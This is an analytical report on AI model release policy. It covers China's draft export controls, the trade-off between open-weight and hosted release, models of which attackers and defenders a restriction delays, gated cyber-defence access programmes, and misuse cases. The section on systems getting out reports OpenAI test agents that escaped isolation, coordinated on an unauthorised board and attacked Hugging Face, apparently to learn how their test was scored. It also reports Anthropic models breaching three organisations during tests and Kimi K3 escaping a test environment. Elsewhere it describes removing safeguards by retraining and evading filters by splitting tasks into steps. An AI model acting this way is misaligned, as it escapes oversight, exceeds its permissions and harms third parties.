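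Some Chinese developers have reportedly reduced their models' offensive hacking abilities too. The draft gives them a more direct reason to do so. A model that is too good at writing attacks might fall under the ban, which no licence can lift, while a weaker one might need only a licence or nothing.

Developers had other reasons to limit their models' hacking abilities. American officials were already considering sanctions on Chinese laboratories, and a model known for hacking would strengthen the case for them. Business customers may also prefer a model that refuses to write malicious code. Weak hacking results don't prove that a developer removed any abilities. K3 did poorly on the hardest hacking tests in July, three months before the draft. A new model that was worse at hacking than its predecessor but better at ordinary programming would be stronger evidence.

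Removing these abilities also hurts defenders, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Chinese open-weight models had recently done well at finding flaws, and companies that use them to check their own software could end up with a less useful tool.

### What Beijing may want

The Commerce Ministry justifies the draft controls on security grounds. It says that non-state actors or malicious entities could use some of these technologies against infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that AI must stay under human control. The bans on malicious code and on models trained on core data fit this explanation. The licence requirement for technology that translates China's minority languages also suggests a concern with domestic security, but it has little to do with keeping AI under human control.

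The draft's proposed automatic approval for open releases is harder to explain on security grounds. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, nobody can monitor its users, so a government worried mainly about misuse would probably check open releases more closely than exports to a single known customer. The hacking ban partly addresses this concern, because it could stop the most dangerous models from being published.

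Beijing may also want to keep valuable technology at home. The registration rule for foreign takeovers and the distinction between selling a model's answers and handing over its weights both serve that purpose. The draft also covers solar and biomedical technologies in which Chinese companies are strong. In *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？*, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 describes these industries as national assets and complains that Chinese solar companies helped create foreign competitors by sending production lines abroad. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping linked intellectual property directly to national security, so Chinese officials may see little difference between keeping technology at home and protecting national security.

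HK01 also describes the draft as a source of bargaining power. The United States controls chips and chipmaking equipment, and China would now have its own controls in areas where it leads. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion from the catalogue's history, since recent additions have mostly covered materials that other countries depend on China for, such as rare earths and magnets. In a software precedent from 2020, Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

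The draft could be an answer to American controls. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI and other technologies. The ministry denies targeting any country but says it followed international practice, and the draft's compute threshold matches an American one. The two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety that month, so Beijing may have wanted something to bargain with, or it may have shared the concerns under discussion.

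The desire to keep technology at home and gain bargaining power explains more of the draft than security concerns do. The draft lets foreigners keep using Chinese models through hosted services while giving Beijing a say over who gets the underlying technology. Beijing's support for open release suggests it still wants foreigners to build on Chinese models. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is still letting models flow out while making clear that it could stop them.

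That power would apply mainly to future releases. Beijing can't recall the copies of K3 already on foreign machines, so an Indian company that has built a product on K3 could keep running it even if Beijing refused a licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) raises the risk for Indian businesses that later Chinese models will arrive late or only as hosted services. The company would then have to stay with an ageing model, rely on a Chinese provider's servers or rebuild its product on a model from another country.

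## What one country's restriction achieves when the other releases

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. If the other country publishes a comparable model, the delay may last only months, and the restriction may hold back defenders of computer systems more than the best-equipped attackers. Restriction is most effective against casual attackers, who have few other ways to get a powerful model. It is also most effective when the other country's models lack the dangerous capability.

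### Four combinations

Here, a country "releases" if its developers publish the weights of their best models, and "restricts" if those developers or their government keep the models on controlled servers or limit who may use them.

| | Users | Attackers | Firms in the restricting country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both release | Choose among the best models of both countries, at close to the cost of running them | Get the same models and can remove the safeguards | Neither country restricts; developers must earn money from hosting or support |
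| Only the US restricts | Turn to Chinese models if they lose access to American ones | Wait for a Chinese model with the skill they need | American firms can charge for their lead but lose customers who don't need it |
| Only China restricts | Turn to American open-weight models | Wait for an American open-weight model with the skill they need | Chinese firms lose foreign users who came for free weights |
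| Both restrict | Depend on permission and price | Use older weights, steal or distil newer models, or trick hosted ones | Firms in both countries can charge more |

A restriction by the United States alone has a different effect from one by China alone. The best American models are hosted, so an American restriction withholds the most capable models, and the public waits some months for Chinese open-weight models of similar ability. A Chinese restriction would withhold the best open-weight models, and its effect would depend on what American developers published instead. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private and no other Chinese model had taken its place, people who rely on open weights would have had to use Amazon's Ergo, which was about three months further behind the frontier in general ability.

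Attackers wait longest for access to advanced models when both countries restrict their release. That arrangement would be hard to maintain because either country could win foreign users from the other by publishing a strong model, and so could a developer in a third country.

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards foreign providers and unapproved tools, where oversight is weaker. He cites a survey by the research firm Gartner of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. The survey was about workplace rules, so it is only indirect evidence of how people would respond to a government restriction.

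### June to November 2026

For most of this period, the United States restricted its best models and China released its own. The clearest example was in June, when a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later, but it matched only an older American model at hacking. The order therefore kept some newer abilities from foreign users while it lasted.

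American restriction and Chinese release continued after the US government lifted the order. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, while American developers kept their best models on their own servers. Most of the restrictions now came from companies rather than the government.

In October and November, China moved partway towards restriction with its draft export controls. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, while Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro. If other Chinese developers had followed Alibaba, both countries would have been restricting their best models. The reverse case, with China restricting its best models and the United States publishing its own, did not occur.

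The American chip rule of November doesn't fit any of the four cases, because it limits computing power rather than access to finished models. It could still make withholding an American model effective for longer, if Chinese developers need more time to train a comparable one.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with available substitutes. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) credits Sayash Kapoor and colleagues with arguing that an open model's risk should be measured this way. For example, GLM-5.3 can already turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks, so another open-weight model with the same skill and a similar cost would add little risk. A model that could reliably break into Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Kimi K3 failed to do, would add much more.

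When two countries compete, this standard lets each developer compare its model with the other country's latest release and correctly conclude that it adds little. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% better than the last at some dangerous task. After ten releases, the newest model would be about 63% better than the one before the first release, although no single release looked alarming. Regulators would therefore also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline.

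Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency may be able to steal a model that a teenager could get only if someone published it.

### Who has to wait

Commey's preprint, first posted in July 2026, turns this point into a mathematical model with three groups:

- **Sophisticated attackers**, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model.
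- **Casual attackers** have few resources and mostly act when public access makes an attack easy.
- **Defenders** are the many organisations and volunteers who find and fix flaws in software.

While a developer withholds its model, each group finds an adequate substitute at its own yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Commey assumes, without measuring, that λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which makes their average waits about 13 and 17 months.

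Releasing the model gives it to everyone at once, but only people who would otherwise have lacked a substitute gain anything. If q is the model's usefulness to a group, the expected gain from release at time t is

q·e^(−λt)

After one year, release adds 0.39q for sophisticated attackers and 0.50q for defenders. For casual attackers with no substitute, λ is close to zero, so release adds nearly the full q. Release therefore helps casual attackers most, followed by defenders and then sophisticated attackers.

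The comparison also changes if a model is more useful to one group than the other. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release adds 0.68 units of ability for attackers and 0.61 for defenders. Defenders may also find substitutes faster than attackers do. If attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both, release adds almost four times as much ability for attackers.

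In July, after AI agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with frontier models. The commercial services, which it did not name, refused the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's staff finished the work on their own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. One incident can't show how often defenders turn to Chinese open-weight models because hosted services refuse their requests.

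### When release beats control

Commey compares release with control over many years by discounting later harms and benefits at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. Under control, a group still gets λ/(λ+ρ) of the discounted access it would have had with immediate release, which is 73% for sophisticated attackers and 67% for defenders. Control therefore reduces defenders' access more than sophisticated attackers' access.

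Control may still be the better choice, because it also limits casual misuse and keeps weights from becoming permanently available. In the simplest version of the model, harm rises in proportion to attackers' ability, and release beats control when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

θ is the net cost of releasing the model divided by the total harm sophisticated attackers would do with it, both calculated as if those attackers could never get a substitute. If they would do 100 units of harm and release would bring 40 units of net benefit in other ways, the net cost is 60, so θ is 0.6 and λ* is about 0.53. In that case, release is better if the attackers would find a substitute in less than about 23 months on average.

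If the other effects of release brought only 20 units of net benefit, θ would be 0.8 and λ* would be 1.4. For release to be better than control, attackers would have to find a substitute in less than about nine months. At the assumed rate of 0.95, release is better in the first example and control is better in the second. If θ is 1 or more, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes, because casual misuse and permanent harm outweigh the other benefits of release. If θ is zero or less, release is always better.

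A more complex version compares four policies and assumes that a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. With the paper's main set of assumptions, higher scores are better:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.067 |
| Immediate open-weight release with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Permanent hosted or gated access | −1.459 |
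| Immediate open-weight release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

The two leading policies are nearly tied. The best early-access period was 1.72 years, but Commey cautions against treating this as a recommendation, partly because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Safeguards help in the model even though sophisticated attackers can remove them, because Commey assumes that they prevent 62% of casual misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%.

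Commey tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs to see how much these results depend on the assumptions. Open release with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages show how often each policy came first within ranges the researcher chose, not how likely it is to be right. Wider ranges raised permanent control's share to 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for release with safeguards.

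The case for control depended more on the amount of casual misuse than on the speed of sophisticated attackers. Control came out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. As sophisticated attackers went from the slowest quarter of the range to the fastest, control's share fell from 25.3% to 12.9%. The assumed benefits of wider access also mattered more than attackers' speed. Showing that a foreign government could soon get a similar model is therefore not enough to justify release.

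Irreversible harm is particularly hard to handle this way. The model represents it as a one-time loss with an assumed value, so it can't be used to determine how much weight a small chance of catastrophe deserves. The developer in the model also commits to a policy at the start. A real developer can withhold an AI model and release it after learning more, but cannot take back published weights, so the comparison may understate the advantage of control.

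### Early access for defenders

A developer can give defenders a model first and publish it later, as a compromise between release and control. Commey counts this as a head start only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ and have exclusive access for τ years, the chance of success is

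μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

Suppose, for illustration, that defenders need three months on average (μ = 4 per year) and have the model to themselves for three months (τ = 0.25 years). If λ, the rate for sophisticated attackers, is 0.95 per year, defenders succeed about 57% of the time. With the paper's main value for μ, 2.5, that falls to 42%.

Extending early access from three months to six would raise the chance that it succeeds from 57% to 74%, but no extension could raise it above 81%. Slow defenders gain much less. If they need two years on average and attackers need three months, a year of early access succeeds only 11% of the time.

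*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same policy as a game. A developer decides how long to reserve a model for defenders, who then race to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. Defenders must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Attackers only need to find the flaw, which they can also do by studying a published patch, and write an exploit. Each side attempts one step a week, with a set chance of success.

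Their estimates for Anthropic's Mythos Preview show why equal access can favour attackers. Each week, attackers have a 31% chance of finding a flaw and, once they have found one, a 26% chance of turning it into an exploit, so they need about seven weeks on average. Defenders with the same model need about ten weeks to ship a patch, which takes another nine weeks to reach all users. If attackers have only the older Claude Opus 4.6, they need almost twelve weeks to write an exploit, so defenders can ship the patch first.

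For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best early-access period is 24 weeks, which would reduce attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release. The length is uncertain because it depends on an assumed cost of delay and halves if there is only one flaw to fix instead of two. The chances of success came from five simulated experts, all run on GPT-5.1, rather than from real attacks and repairs.

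In the game, attackers also have no other way to get the new model or one like it. At the low end of AISI's estimate, open-weight models are four months behind closed ones in hacking, so a Chinese release could end the defenders' head start before 168 days had passed.

### How a foreign release changes the rates

Commey's model can include a foreign release as another route to a substitute. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose a foreign open-weight model arrives at a rate of 2 a year, an average wait of six months, and everyone can use it immediately. The gains from releasing the domestic model after one year would change as follows:

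| Group | λ without the foreign route | Gain from domestic release | λ with the foreign route | Gain from domestic release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 0.39q | 2.95 | 0.05q |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.50q | 2.70 | 0.07q |
| Casual attackers | 0 | q | 2 | 0.14q |

The foreign release helps casual attackers most, because they had no other way to get such a model. This weakens the strongest argument for control, since many of the people it was meant to stop will get a similar model anyway. The effect may be slower in practice, because few casual attackers can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, and a company that hosts it can refuse their requests or close their accounts.

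A ban on using foreign models could leave defenders worse off. If the United States stopped American defenders from using Chinese models, their rate in this example would stay at 0.70, while attackers who ignored the ban would have a rate of 2.95. After a year, only 50% of defenders would have a substitute, compared with 95% of sophisticated attackers. Without the ban, 93% of defenders would have one.

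Early access also becomes less reliable. With the foreign route, the chance that defenders succeed in the earlier three-month example falls from 57% to 47%. The calculation exaggerates this fall because it assumes that a substitute is equally likely to appear at any time, when a comparable Chinese model is much more likely to come out several months after an American one than the next day. If attackers had to wait exactly six months and had no other route, defenders would succeed 63% of the time with three months of early access and 86% with six, and extending it further would add nothing.

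The assumption that each group finds a substitute independently also fits an open release poorly, because an open release reaches everyone on the same day. Using the table's rates, the chance that attackers have a substitute after six months while defenders don't is 20% if the two groups find substitutes independently, and 10% if both use the same foreign release. A foreign release can therefore shorten the delay for attackers without leaving defenders as far behind as they are in the model.

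A foreign model also has to be good enough for the task. An attacker who wanted to break into Chrome still had to wait for a capable enough model after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. A government deciding whether to restrict a model would therefore need a separate estimate for each dangerous skill.

Commey points out that if a foreign government already has an adequate model of its own, restricting a domestic model does nothing to reduce that government's ability. The restriction then makes sense only if it prevents enough casual misuse or permanent harm to make up for what defenders lose.

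### Why one side might release

Commey takes foreign releases as given. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) ask why a company or country would open its model during a race. They assume each player wants to be as far ahead of its best rival, or as little behind, as possible. Opening a model brings outside improvements, a better reputation and easier recruitment, but it also lets rivals learn from the model. A player benefits from opening its model if it gains more than its best rival does.

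Suppose the United States has 100 points of progress and China has 90. If China releases its model openly, it gains 3 points and the United States gains 1. China's deficit shrinks from 10 points to 8, so China would release its model. If the United States releases its model openly, it gains 3 points and China gains 6. The American lead shrinks from 10 points to 7, so the United States would restrict its model.

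Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that players who are behind often have more reason to open their models. This conclusion depends on their assumption that leaders learn little from weaker models. In their analysis of a two-player race, neither the size of the lead nor the other side's decision affects whether a player benefits from opening its models. An American restriction would therefore give China no additional reason to release or withhold its models. With more players, the choices can affect each other, because opening a model might help a third player overtake the leader.

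The prediction fits Moonshot, which trails the best American developers and publishes its weights. It fits Meta less well, because Meta was also behind when it began closing its strongest models. Meta's concern that Chinese developers had learned from Llama suggests that a trailing company can still help its rivals a lot by publishing. The game also leaves out misuse, so it can explain why a developer might publish a model but not whether it should.

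A foreign open release can also change how much a closed developer gains from building a better model. The forum post *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* assumes that customers pay only for what a closed model offers beyond the best free one. Suppose a company's current model is worth $7 a day to a customer, an improved one would be worth $10, and the best open model is worth $5. Over 100 days, the improvement would bring in an extra $300 per customer. If an open model worth $8 appears after 40 days, the improvement would bring in only $240 extra, because from then on the customer would pay $2 a day for the improved model and nothing for the current one.

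By this reasoning, open releases reduce the commercial incentive to race, but companies may not respond that way. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models, so it could quickly lose customers if it stopped improving its models. Governments have other motives, and one that had given up on catching up might spend more on AI after an open release helped its researchers get close to the frontier.

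Regulation can change these choices too. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes a game in which a regulator decides how open a model must be to qualify for legal exemptions, and a developer then chooses how much to release. China's proposed automatic licences for open-source models would create a similar threshold. If the final rules required developers to publish training code as well as weights, some might publish neither.

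Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that openness makes a race closer, so a leader may be unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead. If making an advanced system safe took another six months, a developer with a lead shorter than that could be overtaken while it did the work. He also saw a possible benefit, since a closer race makes it less likely that a small group will gain lasting control.

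Bostrom was writing about openness in code and research, which would help competitors more than releasing weights alone. Even so, Chinese developers are close enough behind that American developers could lose their lead if they all paused for six months. If only one American developer paused, its American competitors would probably overtake it before any Chinese developer did.

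## What can be supervised under hosted, gated and open access

A developer that keeps a model on its servers can check who uses it, monitor what they do, refuse requests, repair the safeguards and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends most of that control, because anyone with a copy can run it unobserved and retrain it to stop refusing. But keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee control. Hackers have got help from hosted American models, and in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked another company.

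### The tools of supervision

**Identity.** The provider of an ordinary hosted service may have little information about a customer beyond an account and a payment card. In June, Anthropic had too little information to tell which of its users were foreign. It requires more from customers who want its models for security work. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), the lowest level of approval requires proof of identity. The next requires proof about the company, controlled credentials and a phishing-resistant login.

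Anthropic requires approved security users to let it keep their data so it can monitor for misuse (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). This is awkward for companies whose requests describe security weaknesses in their own networks. Anthropic plans to let some companies store the data in cloud systems they control. Until then, it exempts organisations that already had permission to use its top models without data retention, so it has less data to review for misuse by some of its most sensitive customers.

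Anthropic tested how well its filters refuse harmful requests by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. For ordinary users, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. For users with the lowest level of approval, they stopped 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. For users at the next level, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, about the same rate as with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The filters are evidently strict with openly offensive operations, but an attacker who splits an operation into harmless-looking steps may do better.

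**Repair and withdrawal.** A provider can fix a weakness for every user at once, or cut off a single customer. But withdrawal can be uneven. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco kept access to an early version of Mythos after the June order, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access.

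The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it. Gomes cites a finding by AISI that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's refusals in minutes. Some hosted models have a similar weakness, because developers let customers retrain them. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the examples customers submit or stop offering retraining, whereas Moonshot can't inspect or stop the retraining of a copy of Kimi K3 on someone else's machines.

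Companies that host open-weight models can still use all these tools on their own customers, though a customer they refuse may find another host.

### What open weights allow instead

Public weights let outsiders inspect a model without the developer's permission and repeat one another's tests on an identical file. Özcan and colleagues describe a scanner called Guardian that has found security problems in thousands of models on Hugging Face. But models are still hard to understand even with access to the weights, and a scanner may miss harmful behavior learned in training.

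Open weights also allow private use, because no provider sees the requests. This lets a hospital keep patient records on its own machines, but it also lets an attacker hide his plans. No technical change to the weights would give privacy only to the hospital.

A downloaded model keeps working if its developer changes policy or goes out of business, and users can adapt it to a local language or trade. This matters most where there are few alternatives. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models need. People elsewhere can send their data abroad or run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers.

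### Who got the gated models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly all human experts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use. After that, the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. Reading 10 million tokens and writing 2 million would then cost $500, compared with $200 on Claude Fable 5 at its July price.

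In June, Anthropic gave Mythos access to about 150 more organisations that met its security requirements, as part of Project Glasswing (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). They were from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* repeats a Financial Times report that the new organisations included Samsung, NATO and ENISA.

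A week later, Anthropic gave the public a restricted version of its next model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, but Fable has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 into a security product and started a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it merged its programmes into three levels:

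| Level | Who can apply | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, universities, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigate incidents, analyse malware and confirm flaws |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test |
| Specialized | A few organisations that test power grids, flight systems, bank transfers and the like | Nearly everything |

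CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet Specialized members. The US government therefore has a say in which foreign banks and power companies get the least restricted version.

OpenAI similarly divided access to the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it classed as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk. The version it sold widely refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it restricted early access to the whole model, 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*.

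### What the approved defenders did with them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that about 50 approved partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the closest thing to a comparison with a publicly available model, though the two versions may not have had the same number of flaws to find.

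Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these by May. They judged 91% to be real and 62% to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

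Many of those reports were recent, so the share was bound to rise. But companies that used the public Opus 4.7 on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to the fact that a company can fix its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually waits for a volunteer. Adding skilled reviewers and paid maintainers might therefore protect open-source users faster than improving the model further.

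By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws and Anthropic's own scans had confirmed another 5,500. More than 33,000 of these flaws were serious. The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, and Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher. Punto Informatico counts over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws, although one patch can fix several. All these totals come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and nobody has measured how many attacks the fixes prevented.

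People without access also benefit when an approved partner fixes software they use. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The maintainers have patched it, but users are protected only once the patch reaches their devices.

Smaller security firms still had to wait. In June, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular complained to SC Media that "the rest of us are still outside the club". Many of these firms could apply from October, but individual researchers can't get Red Team access, however good their record. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* names seven of the countries in the June expansion, none of them in Africa or Latin America, but the full list is longer.

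Simon Willison, an independent programmer who often writes in favour of open models, thought in April that the restriction sounded necessary because software companies needed time to prepare (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The restriction leaves defenders outside the programme facing the same attackers with weaker tools. Admitting more of them reduces this problem but gives attackers more accounts to steal.

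### Attacks with open and closed models

The clearest case of misuse of an open-weight model came in October. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese-linked spying group had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. Targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence firms. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model but also used a commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

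CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers got into nine organisations, fewer than 5% of those they targeted. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions, and the techniques were mostly familiar. The group used login keys from a 2022 file against a Greek government body, which had apparently not replaced them since. AI made it easier to try many targets, but ordinary precautions would have stopped some of the attacks.

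One intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens. At DeepSeek's September list prices, that many tokens would cost roughly $300 to $1,850, depending on the model and time of day, before any discount for repeated text. They would cost about $140 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, so price alone doesn't explain why attackers chose DeepSeek. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, Charles Li of the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 gives weak safeguards as another reason. His company had not recorded an attack that used the stronger Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run.

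How much the open weights contributed depends on where the group ran the model. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have monitored the requests and closed the account, but no AI provider could have done either if the group ran a private copy.

Hosted American models were also misused. NDTV reports that one group used Anthropic's Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network, and that a firm selling hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Li says Western models take much more effort to misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI can also ban such customers and strengthen their filters for everyone else.

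ARTEX, the software that directed the October agents, shows how little withdrawing code achieves once it has been published. Its developer withdrew the code that month because of misuse, but copies and a commercial edition still circulate, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX is a set of tools that works with many models, open or closed, so removing DeepSeek alone would not have disabled it.

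### When the system itself gets out

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, even though their weights were private. OpenAI had set the agents a cyber test and meant to keep them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

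Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Monitoring had not prevented the attack. OpenAI could still stop the agents once it knew, because it controlled the servers, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened from the surviving messages.

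Anthropic had similar failures. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. To do damage, an agent needs tools, a network connection and a flaw in the barrier around it, but not a copy of its own weights.

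Kimi K3 also broke out of an AISI test environment. Ding and Anderson, in a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, write that it did not try to attack other companies' websites, though researchers said the test showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls. Open and closed models therefore both need strong barriers. One company has to build them for a closed model, whereas everyone who gives K3 tools has to build their own, and some may not try to.

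### What the biology trial can tell us

Evidence about biological misuse is thinner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks resembled parts of the work needed to make a virus. The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which about 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group achieved. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but those differences weren't significant either.

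This result is reassuring about novices using the models of that time, and it suggests that good written advice doesn't replace practical skill. But only about nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The models were also more than a year old by December 2026. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show whether a dangerous model would do more harm if its weights were public than if it ran on a company's servers.

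### Does restriction reduce oversight?

Gomes argues that restriction pushes people towards less supervised tools and providers. He bases this partly on evidence that people evade controls, citing an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

That case shows that chip controls can be circumvented, but it offers little evidence about who supervises models. The argument also has a gap, because a private copy of an open-weight model has no outside supervision to begin with. If a restriction leads its user to switch to a hosted service, oversight increases, and if the user ignores the restriction, oversight stays the same. Oversight falls only when people leave a supervised service for a less supervised one, for example if American cloud companies drop Chinese models and their customers turn to careless foreign hosts.

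The opposing argument is that release can't be undone. Özcan and colleagues, writing in July 2025, concede that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn that developers may recognise a dangerous ability only after releasing the model.

Gomes's argument is stronger for models already in circulation, where a ban would mostly affect people who obey it. Before a first release, the argument that a release cannot be undone is stronger, particularly if the model has a dangerous ability that no public model has yet. It doesn't justify withholding small models that sort invoices or spot faulty parts.

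### Designs between open and closed

A developer can filter material about hacking or dangerous biology out of the training data. This leaves less dangerous knowledge for a user to unlock, whereas a model that has only learned to refuse still has that knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect".

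Filtering dangerous material out of the training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove. Dangerous biology depends more on specialised facts, but someone could still retrain the model on the missing material or let it search the internet.

**Safeguards that resist retraining.** Özcan and colleagues describe three methods, all of which they consider early-stage. One trains a model to keep its safeguards when someone tampers with it, another encrypts its parameters so that only people with a key can modify them, and a third, "unlearning", tries to erase particular knowledge after training. AISI found that a few dozen examples can undo current safeguards, which suggests that developers shouldn't yet rely on such methods for a dangerous model.

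Retraining can also weaken safeguards by accident. A clinic that adapts a model to its records might make the model more likely to give harmful advice and not notice, because standard tests often miss the change. Users would therefore need to repeat safety tests after adapting a model, which few small organisations have the skill to do.

A developer can release a model in stages, starting with a few trusted users and widening access as it learns more. Anthropic did this with Mythos. For open weights, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only verified researchers download the most capable models, much as medical databases share genetic records. Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox without getting its weights.

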